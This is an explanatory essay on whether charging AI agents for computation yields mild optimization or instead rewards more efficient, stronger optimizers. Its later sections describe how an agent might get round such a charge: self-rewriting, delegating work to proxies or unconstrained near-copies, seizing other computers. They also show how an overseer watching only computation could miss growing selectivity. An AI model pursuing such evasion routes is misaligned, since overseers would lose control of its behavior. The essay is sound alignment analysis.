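# Compute penalties and the selection of more efficient optimizers

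## Mild optimization and the idea of charging for computation

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without pushing toward extreme solutions. Some researchers want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems to work this way. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Designers will probably get some detail of a goal wrong, and a system that optimizes hard for a flawed goal is more likely to run into the flaw than one that optimizes mildly.

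A compute penalty, one proposal for producing mild optimization, lowers an agent's utility (the number by which the agent ranks outcomes) or a model's training score as the agent or model uses more computation. At some point, the penalty for further computation outweighs the benefit, and the system should stop there. The worry is that the same penalty also favors anything that reaches the same highly optimized result with less computation, such as a better algorithm, an agent that rewrites itself to run faster, or a compact search procedure inside a trained network.

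### The pink car

The standard example, from LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, is a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops. A limited goal is not enough to get this behavior, even if the agent's utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing.

That fails because the agent acts under uncertainty. The paint might peel, or a camera might be faulty, so the agent ranks plans by expected utility, which here is the probability that at least one car is pink. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and only certainty would leave no room for improvement. The agent would therefore guard the car, paint spare cars in case something happened to the first, and test its own cameras. If using a little more energy can always raise the probability slightly, the agent has a reason to use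 all the energy it can get.

Satisficing does not rule out extreme plans, although it seems like a natural fix. The term, from Herbert Simon, means settling for an option that is good enough, which here would mean accepting any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. An extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets that threshold, so the outcome depends on whether the agent's search reaches it before a modest one. The agent may even replace itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer's plans also meet the threshold.

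Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues included mild optimization among the eight topics of *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. They give their own example of how satisficing can fail. An operator tells a clever system to find a strategy with at least a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first strategy the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which may well meet that threshold. They note that satisficing would work if systems always found easy strategies before extreme ones, but that nothing guarantees this order.

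They state the problem informally. They want AI systems and objectives that "don't optimize more than they have to", with plans that are clever enough and no cleverer. Adding a penalty for side effects does not remove this need, because a system can minimize the penalty as intensely as it pursues the goal. In one of their examples, the system spends all its resources on discreetly keeping bystanders from noticing it. They thought many AI systems of the time were mild only because those systems lacked resources and capabilities, and they expected that protection to weaken as systems improved.

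The obvious engineering answer would be regularization, which means adding a term to a system's objective that discourages some unwanted property. But the agenda states that it is "not yet clear how to measure optimization", and it reports no known attempt to regularize against an excess of it. Its partial answers include early stopping (halting a training run before the model overfits its data) and quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best fraction of actions. Designers can count computation, however, which is much of the appeal of charging for it.

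### A price on thinking

In its simplest form a compute penalty replaces the agent's utility with

score = task utility − price × computation,

where the price is the utility lost per unit of computation. The units could be arithmetic operations, seconds of processor time or joules.

In a version of the pink car example with invented numbers, a modest plan takes 1 unit of computation to find and succeeds with probability 0.999, while an elaborate plan takes 1,000 units and succeeds with probability 0.9999. Without a compute penalty, the agent prefers the elaborate plan. With a penalty of 0.00001 per unit, the modest plan scores 0.99899 and the elaborate one 0.98990, so the agent chooses the modest plan. Any penalty above roughly 0.0000009 per unit would have been enough. The penalty therefore ranks the modest plan strictly above the elaborate one, which the satisficing threshold could not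 do.

This result depends on the elaborate plan taking 1,000 units of computation to find. If a better planner could find the same plan with 10 units, that plan would score 0.9998 and win at the same penalty rate. The penalty also applies only to thinking, so a plan with extreme effects can still have a small penalty if it is easy to find. Painting ten thousand spare cars is a lot of work, but it is not a hard plan to think of, and neither is making as many paperclips as possible.

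A designer can put the charge in one of two places, and the mechanism differs between them.

A compute penalty in an agent's own utility function gives the agent a reason to use less computation. When two courses of action have equal results, the agent prefers the one that uses less computation. This assumes that the agent can represent its own thinking as part of the world. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment (2022) considers agents of this kind, whose utility depends heavily on the parts of the environment that make up their own thought processes. She suggests that such a utility function might induce mild behavior, and calls her arguments rough and exploratory.

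A compute penalty in the training objective selects for efficient models. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to raise its training score, so under the penalty it favors variants that do the task equally well with less computation. The resulting model need not represent computation or the penalty, or have any preference for efficiency.

The difference matters in practice because an agent with a reason to save computation can act on it in ways that nobody tried during training, such as rewriting its own code or handing work to a machine whose computation the penalty does not cover. Selection can only choose among the variants that training produces. However, if an internal search procedure scored well and used little computation, training would tend to keep it even if the model had no information about the penalty. (Alignment researchers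 call a trained model that itself optimizes for some objective a mesa-optimizer.) Arguments about compute penalties often switch between the two mechanisms, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Optimization power in bits

The agenda's complaint about measurement has a partial answer, and one of its own authors had proposed it eight years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, suggested measuring an optimization process by how small a target it hits. He gave the fuller definition that October, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs two ingredients: a preference ordering over outcomes, and a measure on the space of outcomes, which in a finite space can be a simple count. Take every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, and find what fraction of the whole space those outcomes occupy. Then

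optimization power = log₂ (1 / that fraction).

The result is measured in bits. An outcome in the best half of the space took 1 bit, and one in the best millionth took about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough, so a random search would need twice as many draws on average, or 2ᵏ draws for k bits. Where an agent's preferences and the likely consequences of its actions are known, Yudkowsky applies the same idea to plans and asks what fraction of all possible plans have such a high expected utility, which is the version that best fits the pink car.

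Optimization power alone doesn't account for the resources an optimizer uses. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that on such a measure the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. In the post, Yudkowsky divided optimization power by the resources used and called the result intelligence: "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization." He had heard a senior AI researcher propose rating systems by their memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, but he thought a system's intelligence depended on how much it achieved with those resources. By the same standard he considered evolution stupid next to human engineers, who use far less time and material, even though they could not yet build a butterfly. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, published on 28 October 2008, he suggested dividing instead by the amount of prior optimization that had gone into making the system.

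Under this definition, a compute penalty rewards intelligence. If the result stays at k bits while computation falls, the penalized score rises, and so does efficiency, which from here on means bits per unit of computation. This is in tension with the MIRI agenda, in which Taylor and colleagues suggest, as a first step, looking for a regularizer that penalizes high intelligence but still lets the system reach its goal quickly and with few wasted resources. Reaching a goal with few wasted resources is close to what Yudkowsky means by intelligence. Taylor and colleagues also repeat Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any objective gives a capable agent reasons to become more resource-efficient and to improve its own cognition. A compute penalty directly rewards efficiency gains that such an agent would already have reason to pursue.

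However, the link between the penalty and Yudkowsky's definition holds only when the result is fixed. The penalty subtracts an amount for the computation used, while the definition divides by the computation, so the two can rank systems differently. In random search, a single draw yields about 1.4 bits on average for one unit of work, while the best of a million draws yields about 21 bits, or 0.00002 bits per unit. The ratio therefore rates the single draw as nearly 70,000 times more intelligent, which is implausible. A penalized agent may well prefer the million draws if the task is valuable enough and the penalty per unit is small.

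### What the definition leaves open

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's ratio, saying that merely dividing by resources made little sense and that one should describe output as a function of several inputs, as economists do for a factory. Yudkowsky largely conceded this in the next day's post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller, and he thought the second mind was probably better designed. He called dividing by total resources "handwaving" and wrote that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

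The partial ordering is enough for the argument about compute penalties, which depends only on the claim that getting the same result with less computation is an improvement. Nobody in the exchange disputed that claim.

The choice of units is harder to dismiss. Under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of Yudkowsky's essay, the commenter Richard Kennaway asked whether optimization should be measured as a rate in bits per second. He noted that this rate would be proportional to clock speed, yet running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent. Measuring operations, memory or energy gives different rankings again, and Yudkowsky could find no neutral way to convert between processor time and memory. If a designer penalizes only operations, a system can improve its score by storing more and calculating less.

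The number of bits also depends on which space of possibilities is chosen. Suppose a program wins a game of chess. If the space holds only a win, a draw and a loss, equally weighted, the win took log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If it holds every sequence of forty moves, with around 35 legal choices each time, the same performance could count for as much as 205 bits. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* made a related point by comparing two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits of which no two neighbors differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success takes 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success takes fewer bits, yet this task is hard, while a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first looks easy because a human sees the short program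 at once, and that a searcher who could only test random strings would find it harder. That seems right, but it means that the number of bits does not measure how difficult a task is for any particular system.

No agreed measure has since settled these questions. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong thread, contains a dispute over whether Yudkowsky's measure already accounts implicitly for the computation used. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) was still comparing candidate definitions and hoping for a standard measure like the one Claude Shannon gave for information. Bits are still usable when the space and the ordering stay fixed, as they do when comparing how much a given agent optimizes with and without a compute penalty.

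### Effort and extremity

A compute penalty acts on effort, the amount of computation a system uses, while mild optimization concerns extremity, how far into the tail of possible outcomes the system reaches. A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted to confusing the two for years, but chess shows how easily they can diverge.

Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a brute-force program running on very large hardware. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, it used 32 processors and evaluated 200 million positions per second. Yudkowsky and Rogstad point out in *Deep Blue* that modern programs play much better chess on much less computing power. A phone can now run an engine that would beat the 1997 machine. Under the formula above, the phone engine has higher task utility and uses less computation, so it scores higher than Deep Blue whether the penalty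 rate is zero or any positive number.

Within a single program, more computation leads to more extreme optimization. A game-playing engine that looks further ahead usually plays better, and Taylor and colleagues mention that game developers restrict search depth to give human players a chance. Capping or charging for computation can therefore restrain a fixed algorithm, but this becomes less reliable when the algorithm can change.

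A lookup table takes the separation further. Chess programmers have computed tables that hold the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including some forced wins of more than 500 moves. A program with such a table plays these endings perfectly, which is as extreme as chess allows. A penalty on run-time computation would hardly affect it, because it only looks up the positions it could move to and picks the best. The optimization happened earlier, when a large computer worked backward from every checkmate and stored the results. Yudkowsky similarly observes that Deep Blue took its programmers a one-time effort, although the program itself had to search afresh in every game. His alternative divisor, prior optimization, would count the work of building the table, which a penalty on run time alone leaves out.

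LessWrong's page applies the point to agents. A sufficiently advanced human eventually gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, because that is easier and takes only bounded effort. Building a second system that optimizes hard should not count as mild optimization, even if it took the first system little effort.

### Three claims about the charge

The objection that compute penalties breed strong optimizers can mean several things, which need separate tests.

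1. **The charge raises efficiency.** The system obtains more bits of optimization per unit of computation than it would without the charge.
2. **The charge raises total optimization.** The system's results are more selective, in bits, than they would have been without the charge.
3. **The charge produces something close to a maximizer.** The system ends up near the most extreme result it could reach.

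Higher efficiency does not imply more total optimization. An agent that goes from 20 bits for 100 units of computation to 15 bits for 10 units has raised its efficiency from 0.2 to 1.5 bits per unit, but it now aims at a target 32 times larger. By the standard of the pink car example, that is an improvement. An agent that optimizes more in total is also not necessarily a maximizer. If it moves from 20 bits to 25 when the best plan within its reach is 200 bits, it is still far from maximizing. The chess examples support the claim about efficiency and show that very strong play can take little computation, but they do not establish that a compute penalty would make an agent play more strongly than it would without one.

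## How a price on search works before and after search becomes cheaper

A compute penalty restrains a search algorithm that stays the same, but algorithms get faster, as the chess engine on a phone shows. A small model from Megan Kinniment's 2022 post on mild behavior lets us calculate how much this matters. In her model, the agent plays a slot machine that sells random tickets.

### The ticket model

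For a flat fee, the machine prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1, all numbers being equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as they like but can cash in only the best one. Each ticket stands for a plan, and its number is the plan's task utility. The fee stands for the penalty on the computation needed to find and evaluate a plan. The agent's total utility is the task utility of the plan it chooses minus the penalties for all the plans it evaluated.

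Suppose the best ticket so far is worth b and another one costs c. The new ticket beats b with probability 1 − b. If it does, its value lies somewhere between b and 1, so the improvement averages (1 − b)/2. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore

(1 − b) × (1 − b)/2 = (1 − b)²/2.

Drawing again is worthwhile while this exceeds c, so the agent should stop once

b > 1 − √(2c).

Looking one draw ahead is enough to decide whether to continue, because the gain from a draw shrinks as b rises. If one more draw isn't worth the penalty, a longer run of draws isn't either.

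With c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.80. An agent whose best ticket is worth 0.71 expects to gain 0.042 from another draw, which is more than the fee, so it continues. If it then draws 0.84, the expected gain from another draw is only about 0.013, so the agent stops. One ticket in five exceeds the threshold, so the search takes 5 draws on average. The winning ticket is worth 0.90 on average, which leaves the agent with 0.80 after 0.10 in fees. This average net value equals the threshold at any fee low enough for the agent to search at all.

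Accepting only a ticket from the best fifth takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of optimization power. The chosen ticket is usually better than the threshold requires, which adds another 1.4 bits on average whatever the price on search, so the figures below count only the threshold.

The argument for the penalty is that, with a fixed algorithm, a higher price c makes the search milder. Each fourfold increase in c removes one bit. At c = 0.08 the agent accepts anything above 0.60, after 2.5 draws on average, and at c = 0.32 it accepts anything above 0.20. At c = 0.5 the first ticket is worth its price on average, and above that the agent doesn't search. If draws were free, it would keep drawing until it held a ticket worth exactly 1.

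Kinniment points out that this agent behaves like a satisficer even though it is maximizing its expected utility. Its threshold comes from the penalty on searching, so no designer had to choose one. She suggests that this mildness might therefore survive when the agent reflects on its own design, and might even make the agent less likely to find ways around a badly specified penalty. Her calculation assumes that the penalty is perfectly specified and the same for every draw, and that the agent knows the distribution of ticket values. She also expects that a real penalty would apply to carrying out a plan as well as finding it, which would affect which plans the agent prefers as well as how long it searches.

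Although the agent in this model has no reason to abandon its stopping rule, it does have a reason to make each draw use less compute. Doing so raises the threshold that the rule produces.

### Draws that take a hundredth of the computation

Kinniment keeps the cost of a draw fixed. The calculations from here on extend her model and do not come from her post.

Suppose an ordinary draw takes one unit of computation, priced at 0.02 per unit. The agent then acquires an algorithm that produces and evaluates a ticket with a hundredth of the computation. The price per unit stays the same, so the cost per draw falls to 0.0002. The same stopping rule gives the following results.

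| | Original algorithm | Improved algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per draw | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Expected draws | 5 | 50 |
| Optimization power | 2.3 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Computation used | 5 units | 0.5 units |
| Net value | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Computation falls by 90%, while the share of tickets that the agent will accept shrinks from one in five to one in fifty. An overseer who watches only computation would see the agent making less effort, even though it has become more selective.

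In the pink car example, suppose the elaborate plans, such as guarding the car and painting spares, make up the top 1% of tickets. The original agent picks at random from the top 20%, so it gets an elaborate plan 5% of the time. The improved agent picks at random from the top 2%, so it gets one 50% of the time.

More generally, if each draw takes 1/r as much computation, the agent makes √r times as many draws, uses 1/√r as much computation in total and gains ½ log₂ r bits. A fourfold improvement adds one bit, which exactly cancels the effect of a fourfold increase in price. A hundredfold improvement adds 3.3 bits, so the overseer would have to raise the price from 0.02 to 2 per unit to restore the old threshold.

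### How the price changes the reward for efficiency

At a price of 0.02, the improvement lifts the agent's net value from 0.80 to 0.98, a reward of 0.18 per task. The original agent's net value is 1 − √(2c), and the improvement cuts the square root to a tenth, so the reward is

0.9 × √(2c).

Quadrupling the price therefore doubles the reward for efficiency. This formula holds up to a price of 0.5, where the original agent stops searching.

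| Price per unit | Original threshold | Improved threshold | Reward per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | no search | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 | no search | 0 | 0 |

The reward peaks at 0.9 when the price is 0.5, because the original agent then gets nothing from searching and everything the improved agent earns is a gain. Raising the price further reduces the improved agent's earnings without affecting the original agent, so the reward falls until it reaches zero at a price of 50, where the improved agent also stops searching. A designer could in principle set the price so high that this improvement isn't worth having, but the agent would then do nothing at all, and a thousandfold improvement would still be worth having at that price.

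The improvement also has to be worth developing. If development costs K, in units of utility, and the agent expects n future tasks, then at a price of 0.02 the improvement pays when

0.18n > K.

With K = 10, the agent needs at least 56 future tasks to justify making the improvement. At a price of 0.005 it needs 112, and at 0.08 only 28. An agent that cares about only one task would give up at most 0.18 for the improvement.

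The incentive weakens as the agent improves. After the first hundredfold gain at a price of 0.02, a second one is worth only 0.018 per task, because the agent's net value is already 0.98 and cannot exceed 1. The agent would make the second improvement only if it took far fewer resources to develop or if many more tasks lay ahead.

### Energy prices and invention

Economists have studied a similar incentive for inputs such as labor and energy. Hicks (1932), in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, called a change in relative prices "a spur to invention" of methods that save the input that has become more expensive, an effect now known as induced innovation. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested this on US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices had a strongly significant positive effect on energy-efficient innovation.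 In *Lessons From Patents* (2003), he gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a 10% higher price leads to about 3.5% more energy patenting, with over half of the effect within five years. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, estimate that raising natural gas prices by the social cost of carbon would increase patenting in clean electricity by roughly a third. Efficiency gains also have a rebound effect: they make energy services cheaper, so people use more of them and lose part of the expected saving. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound across the whole economy may erode more than half of the expected savings. This evidence comes from markets with many inventors and buyers, so it supports the direction of the effect in the ticket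 model but not its size.

### Whether total computation falls

*How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) defines rebound as 1 minus the ratio of the actual saving to the potential saving. If the improved agent had kept to five draws, its computation would have fallen from 5 units to 0.05, a potential saving of 4.95. The actual saving was 4.5, so the rebound is about 9%. A rebound that small would be good for saving energy, but it is not very reassuring for mild optimization, because the agent now makes fifty draws instead of five with the remaining half unit of computation.

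The fall in computation also depends on diminishing returns to search, which the model has because ticket values are capped at 1. The table below shows the results of the same stopping rule for other distributions of ticket values, at prices low enough for the original agent to search.

| Ticket values | Expected draws at cost c | Computation after draws become 100 times cheaper | Bits gained | Reward for the improvement as the price rises |
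|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with a share p passing | 1/p | 100 times less | 0 | rises |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/√(2c) | 10 times less | 3.3 | rises |
| No ceiling, thin tail (a share e⁻ˣ exceeds x) | 1/c | unchanged | 6.6 | stays the same |
| No ceiling, heavy tail (a share 1/x² exceeds x, from x = 1) | 1/c² | 100 times more | 13.3 | falls |

In the pass-or-fail case, reducing the compute needed for search does no harm. The agent still stops at the first ticket that passes, but uses less compute to find it. A task with a definite answer that the agent can check might work this way. The pink car task does not, because the agent can nearly always find a slightly more reliable plan.

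The last column follows from a general rule. Making each draw 1% cheaper is worth about 1% of what the agent spends on search, because the agent can keep the same stopping rule and save that amount. In the uniform case, the agent spends 0.10 per task at a price of 0.02 and 0.20 at a price of 0.08, so efficiency is worth more at the higher price. In the heavy-tailed case, a higher price reduces the number of draws so much that total spending falls, so efficiency is worth less.

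Economists would describe this using the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. When the elasticity is below one, a higher price raises spending on search and so the reward for efficiency. In that case, total computation also falls when each draw needs less computation. The two parts of the worry therefore occur together, because an overseer who watches computation will see it drop after the improvement in the same cases where a higher price makes efficiency more attractive. When the elasticity is above one, computation rises after the improvement, which at least warns the overseer.

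*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives the matching condition for the AI industry: total spending on computation rises after a price cut only if the elasticity exceeds one. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates of the elasticity for cloud computing: about 0.5, a range of 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of virtual machines, and 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. Most of these are below one, like the uniform model's 0.5. However, they measure how much computation customers buy, and a single agent deciding how long to search may respond to prices quite differently.

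*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have virtually unbounded demand for computation. Greater efficiency allows them longer chains of thought and deeper search trees, and the paper argues that demand has no natural saturation point as long as more computation improves performance. That condition is too weak to support the conclusion. In the uniform model, more draws always improve the expected result, yet the agent uses less computation after search becomes more efficient. The outcome depends on how quickly the gains from more computation shrink, which probably differs a lot between tasks.

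### The price and the supply of improvements

The reward of 0.18 also depends on the price staying at 0.02 after the improvement. An agent that expected the overseer to respond by charging 2 per unit would expect a net value of 0.80 with or without the better algorithm, so it would have no reason to develop it.

A price can make an improvement worth looking for, but it can't guarantee that one exists. In Popp's data, patenting for most energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. He attributes the early decline to diminishing returns, since each discovery makes further improvement harder. A constant compute penalty might likewise lead to many improvements at first and few later.

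China's response to US export controls on advanced chips may be an example in AI. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls raised the cost of AI development in China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 systems with chips designed to comply with them. The paper presents compute-efficient models and software optimization as part of China's response. Developers elsewhere were also looking for cheaper methods at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the controls.

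Hicks distinguished induced inventions that are profitable only at the new prices from those that would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had known about them. He thought the second kind was perhaps not very common, but considered it the only kind really dangerous to workers' real income. A faster search algorithm can be of the second kind. Once developed, the hundredfold improvement raises the agent's net value at any positive price below 50, so it would also have been worth using at prices lower than the one that led the agent to develop it. If a designer's charge leads an agent to find such an algorithm, later removing the charge won't make the agent give it up. The agent may, however, give up large stored tables that replace calculation, because the tables use more memory and may be worth using only while computation is expensive.

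### Comparing the charge with no charge

Showing that a charge raises total optimization requires comparing the same agent with and without the charge. If computation were free, the agent in Kinniment's model would never stop drawing, so no charge could make it more selective. In practice, computation always uses electricity and time. Suppose these cost the agent 0.005 per unit of computation and the charge adds 0.015, for a total of 0.02. The agent expects 100 tasks and can get the hundredfold improvement for a development cost of 10, which the charge does not affect.

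Without the charge, the improvement is worth 9 over the 100 tasks, so the agent does not develop it and searches with a threshold of 0.90, which takes 3.3 bits. With the charge, the improvement is worth 18, so the agent develops it and searches with a threshold of 0.98, which takes 5.6 bits. The charge therefore raises total optimization by 2.3 bits.

This reversal happens only when the development cost is between 9 and 18. Below 9, the agent develops the improvement with or without the charge, and the charge lowers its threshold from 0.99 to 0.98. Above 18, the agent never develops the improvement, and the charge lowers its threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. In both cases, the charge removes one bit, as intended.

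The result can also change if the charge applies to development. Suppose developing the improvement takes 1,000 units of computation, at the same price as searching. Without the charge, development costs 5 and brings in 9, so the agent goes ahead and uses a threshold of 0.99, or 6.6 bits. With the charge, development costs 20 and brings in 18, so the agent keeps the old algorithm and uses a threshold of 0.80, or 2.3 bits. The charge therefore removes 4.3 bits, far more than it would with a fixed algorithm.

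The difference arises because the cost of development, when charged, rises in proportion to the price, while the value of the improvement rises only with the price's square root. Quadrupling the price, for example, makes development four times as expensive but the improvement only twice as valuable. A higher price therefore discourages improvement when development is fully charged and encourages it when development is not charged.

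Developing better algorithms seems to take substantial computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which estimates the computation used to develop a catalog of innovations, notes that researchers have to run experiments to develop and validate new methods, and that some innovations require training large models. A penalty on all of this computation could slow the work down. But a penalty in an agent's utility function may cover only the agent's own computation at run time. If engineers supply the better algorithm, or the agent develops it on hardware that the penalty doesn't cover, developing it incurs no penalty.

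The model supports the claim about efficiency whenever the charge causes an agent to develop an improvement. In the example with a development cost of 10, the agent gets about 0.33 bits per unit of computation without the charge and about 11 with it. The claim about total optimization holds more narrowly, only when the improvement is available, the charge determines whether the agent develops it, and the saving per draw outweighs the added charge.

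The model gives little support to the third claim, that a charge produces something close to a maximizer. The agent approaches a value of 1 only as the cost per draw approaches zero. A threshold of 0.9999 requires a cost per draw of 0.000000005, which at a price of 0.02 means an algorithm four million times more efficient than the original. An agent that had already made the first hundredfold improvement would gain less than 0.02 per task from this further one, so the search for it would be worthwhile only if it cost very little or the agent had a very large number of tasks.

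## Self-improvement as a response to a compute charge

The ticket model assumes the agent can obtain the better algorithm at a known cost. An agent that can edit its own code could look for such an algorithm itself, and a compute charge would give it a reason to.

### The efficiency drive

Capable agents probably have a reason to make themselves more efficient even without a compute charge. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) describes "drives", which are tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show unless something counteracts them. He counts the efficient use of resources as one of these drives. In the published version, Omohundro (2008) argues that changes to a system's own software or hardware are especially valuable because they last for the system's entire future.

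The clearest example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot has reason to seek a more efficient search algorithm because it uses resources to discover and install the algorithm only once but benefits for as long as it operates. The earlier it makes the improvement, the more it gains.

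The robot can also play better by running its old algorithm on more computers, and Omohundro expects it to seek those too, even if it has to break into them. Using twice as many processors doubles a compute charge, while an algorithm that does the same search with half the operations halves it. The charge therefore weakens one worrying motive, to acquire computing power, but strengthens the motive to become more efficient.

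A compute charge also affects which efficiency gains the agent looks for. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system divides its resources so that a little more of any resource, in any part of the system, would add the same expected utility. A charge on computation but not memory therefore gives the agent a reason to store more and calculate less.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions that an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible would be an exception to the drives, because this goal limits its growth and power. A compute charge gives an agent only part of that goal, because the agent still has a task to do. Kinniment describes a case where the exception might still apply. An agent has to solve a fixed set of puzzles under a compute penalty, and once it is confident in its answers, the penalty for further checking outweighs the benefit. Its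 best option is then to minimize its future computation, possibly by turning itself off.

That agent has little use for a better algorithm because it has no later tasks. Omohundro's argument is much stronger for an agent with an open-ended goal, such as winning as many games as possible.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives an exact rule for when a program should rewrite itself. It describes a theoretical machine whose software has two parts, a problem solver that acts on the environment and a proof searcher that looks for useful changes to the software. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, knowledge of the environment, and utility function. The utility function is usually the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The axioms also state how much computation each hardware instruction uses, so a designer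 could add a compute charge there.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It looks for a proof that, at some time t,

u(rewrite at t) > u(keep the current program at t),

where u is expected utility. Once it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The utility function counts the computational cost of all actions, so a rewrite that takes more time to install than it will ever save does not pass.

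The right-hand side includes everything the current program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. If waiting for that rewrite were better, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and provided they are consistent.

Gains in efficiency can be among the easier changes to justify. Justifying a faster way to produce the same output mostly requires facts about the code and the hardware, whereas a new way of acting in the world would require a proof about the environment. The machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. In Schmidhuber's example, the change doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so the proof may be easy whatever the exact utilities are. With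 a compute charge, the value of such a rewrite rises by the charge per instruction times the net number of instructions it saves.

However, the same rule can make the machine simpler. If repeating one action forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting, but a designer who wants mild optimization might welcome this outcome. In another example, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years spends 10 of them building faster hardware because that raises its expected reward. A compute charge makes it more likely that the machine will delete software where extra computation adds little reward, but it does not rule out building faster hardware.

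The machine has no reason to delete the charge from its utility function. It may change that function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old one, which would still penalize computation. Omohundro likewise expects systems to protect their utility functions, except in a few unusual cases. The agent can, however, reduce the computation that is charged, either by becoming more efficient or by moving the work elsewhere. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, suggests that a system with an aversion to changing its own code might build proxy agents to do the modified computation. Using proxies would also let an agent avoid a charge that covers only its own processor.

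The Gödel machine is a weak prediction about real agents. It has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and its initial proof search can be extremely slow. The search divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their prior probability. If there are ten equally likely instructions, a particular program of 50 instructions gets about 1 part in 10⁵⁰ of the time. The design does show that an agent can account for the resources its own thinking uses and still have good reason to rewrite itself.

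### Acting before finding an escape

In her post, Kinniment replies to the worry that an agent will get around the charge. She assumes that the charge is badly specified, so the agent can avoid it by delegating computation to something the charge does not cover. A commenter suggested that the agent could build a near-copy of itself without the constraint, since it wants only its own thinking to be efficient. Kinniment answered that her argument was meant to address this kind of problem.

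She argues that the charge still applies to the agent's thinking until it escapes, so the agent stops at the first plan that is good enough. If the threshold is low and many ordinary plans meet it, the agent will probably carry out one of those, even though escaping would score far higher. A flawed charge may therefore partly prevent the agent from escaping it.

The ticket model can be used to quantify this, although Kinniment does not do so. Suppose the plans that escape the charge are the best 0.1% of tickets. If search were free, the agent would keep drawing and eventually choose one of them. With a charge of 0.02 per draw, it accepts any ticket in the best 20%, so its chance of choosing an escape plan is 0.1/20, or 0.5%.

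The charge still applies in full to whatever computation a more efficient algorithm uses, so finding one is not an escape. But the agent has to search for the improvement too, so by Kinniment's reasoning a mild agent may do its task before it finds a good rewrite. If it does find one, the charge protects less well. After the hundredfold improvement from the earlier example, the agent accepts only the best 2% of tickets, which raises the chance of an escape from 0.5% to 5%.

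Kinniment describes a similar feedback for partial escapes. A small escape lowers the charge for thinking, so the agent becomes less mild at later steps and further escapes become more likely. She warns that this could cause sharp transitions from satisficing to maximizing that are hard to anticipate. After a complete escape, the agent goes back to maximizing expected utility at the next step. The charge would then have delayed maximizing but not prevented it, though an agent with no charge would have maximized from the start.

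Even a small chance of escape becomes large if the agent keeps acting. If the chance is p at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |

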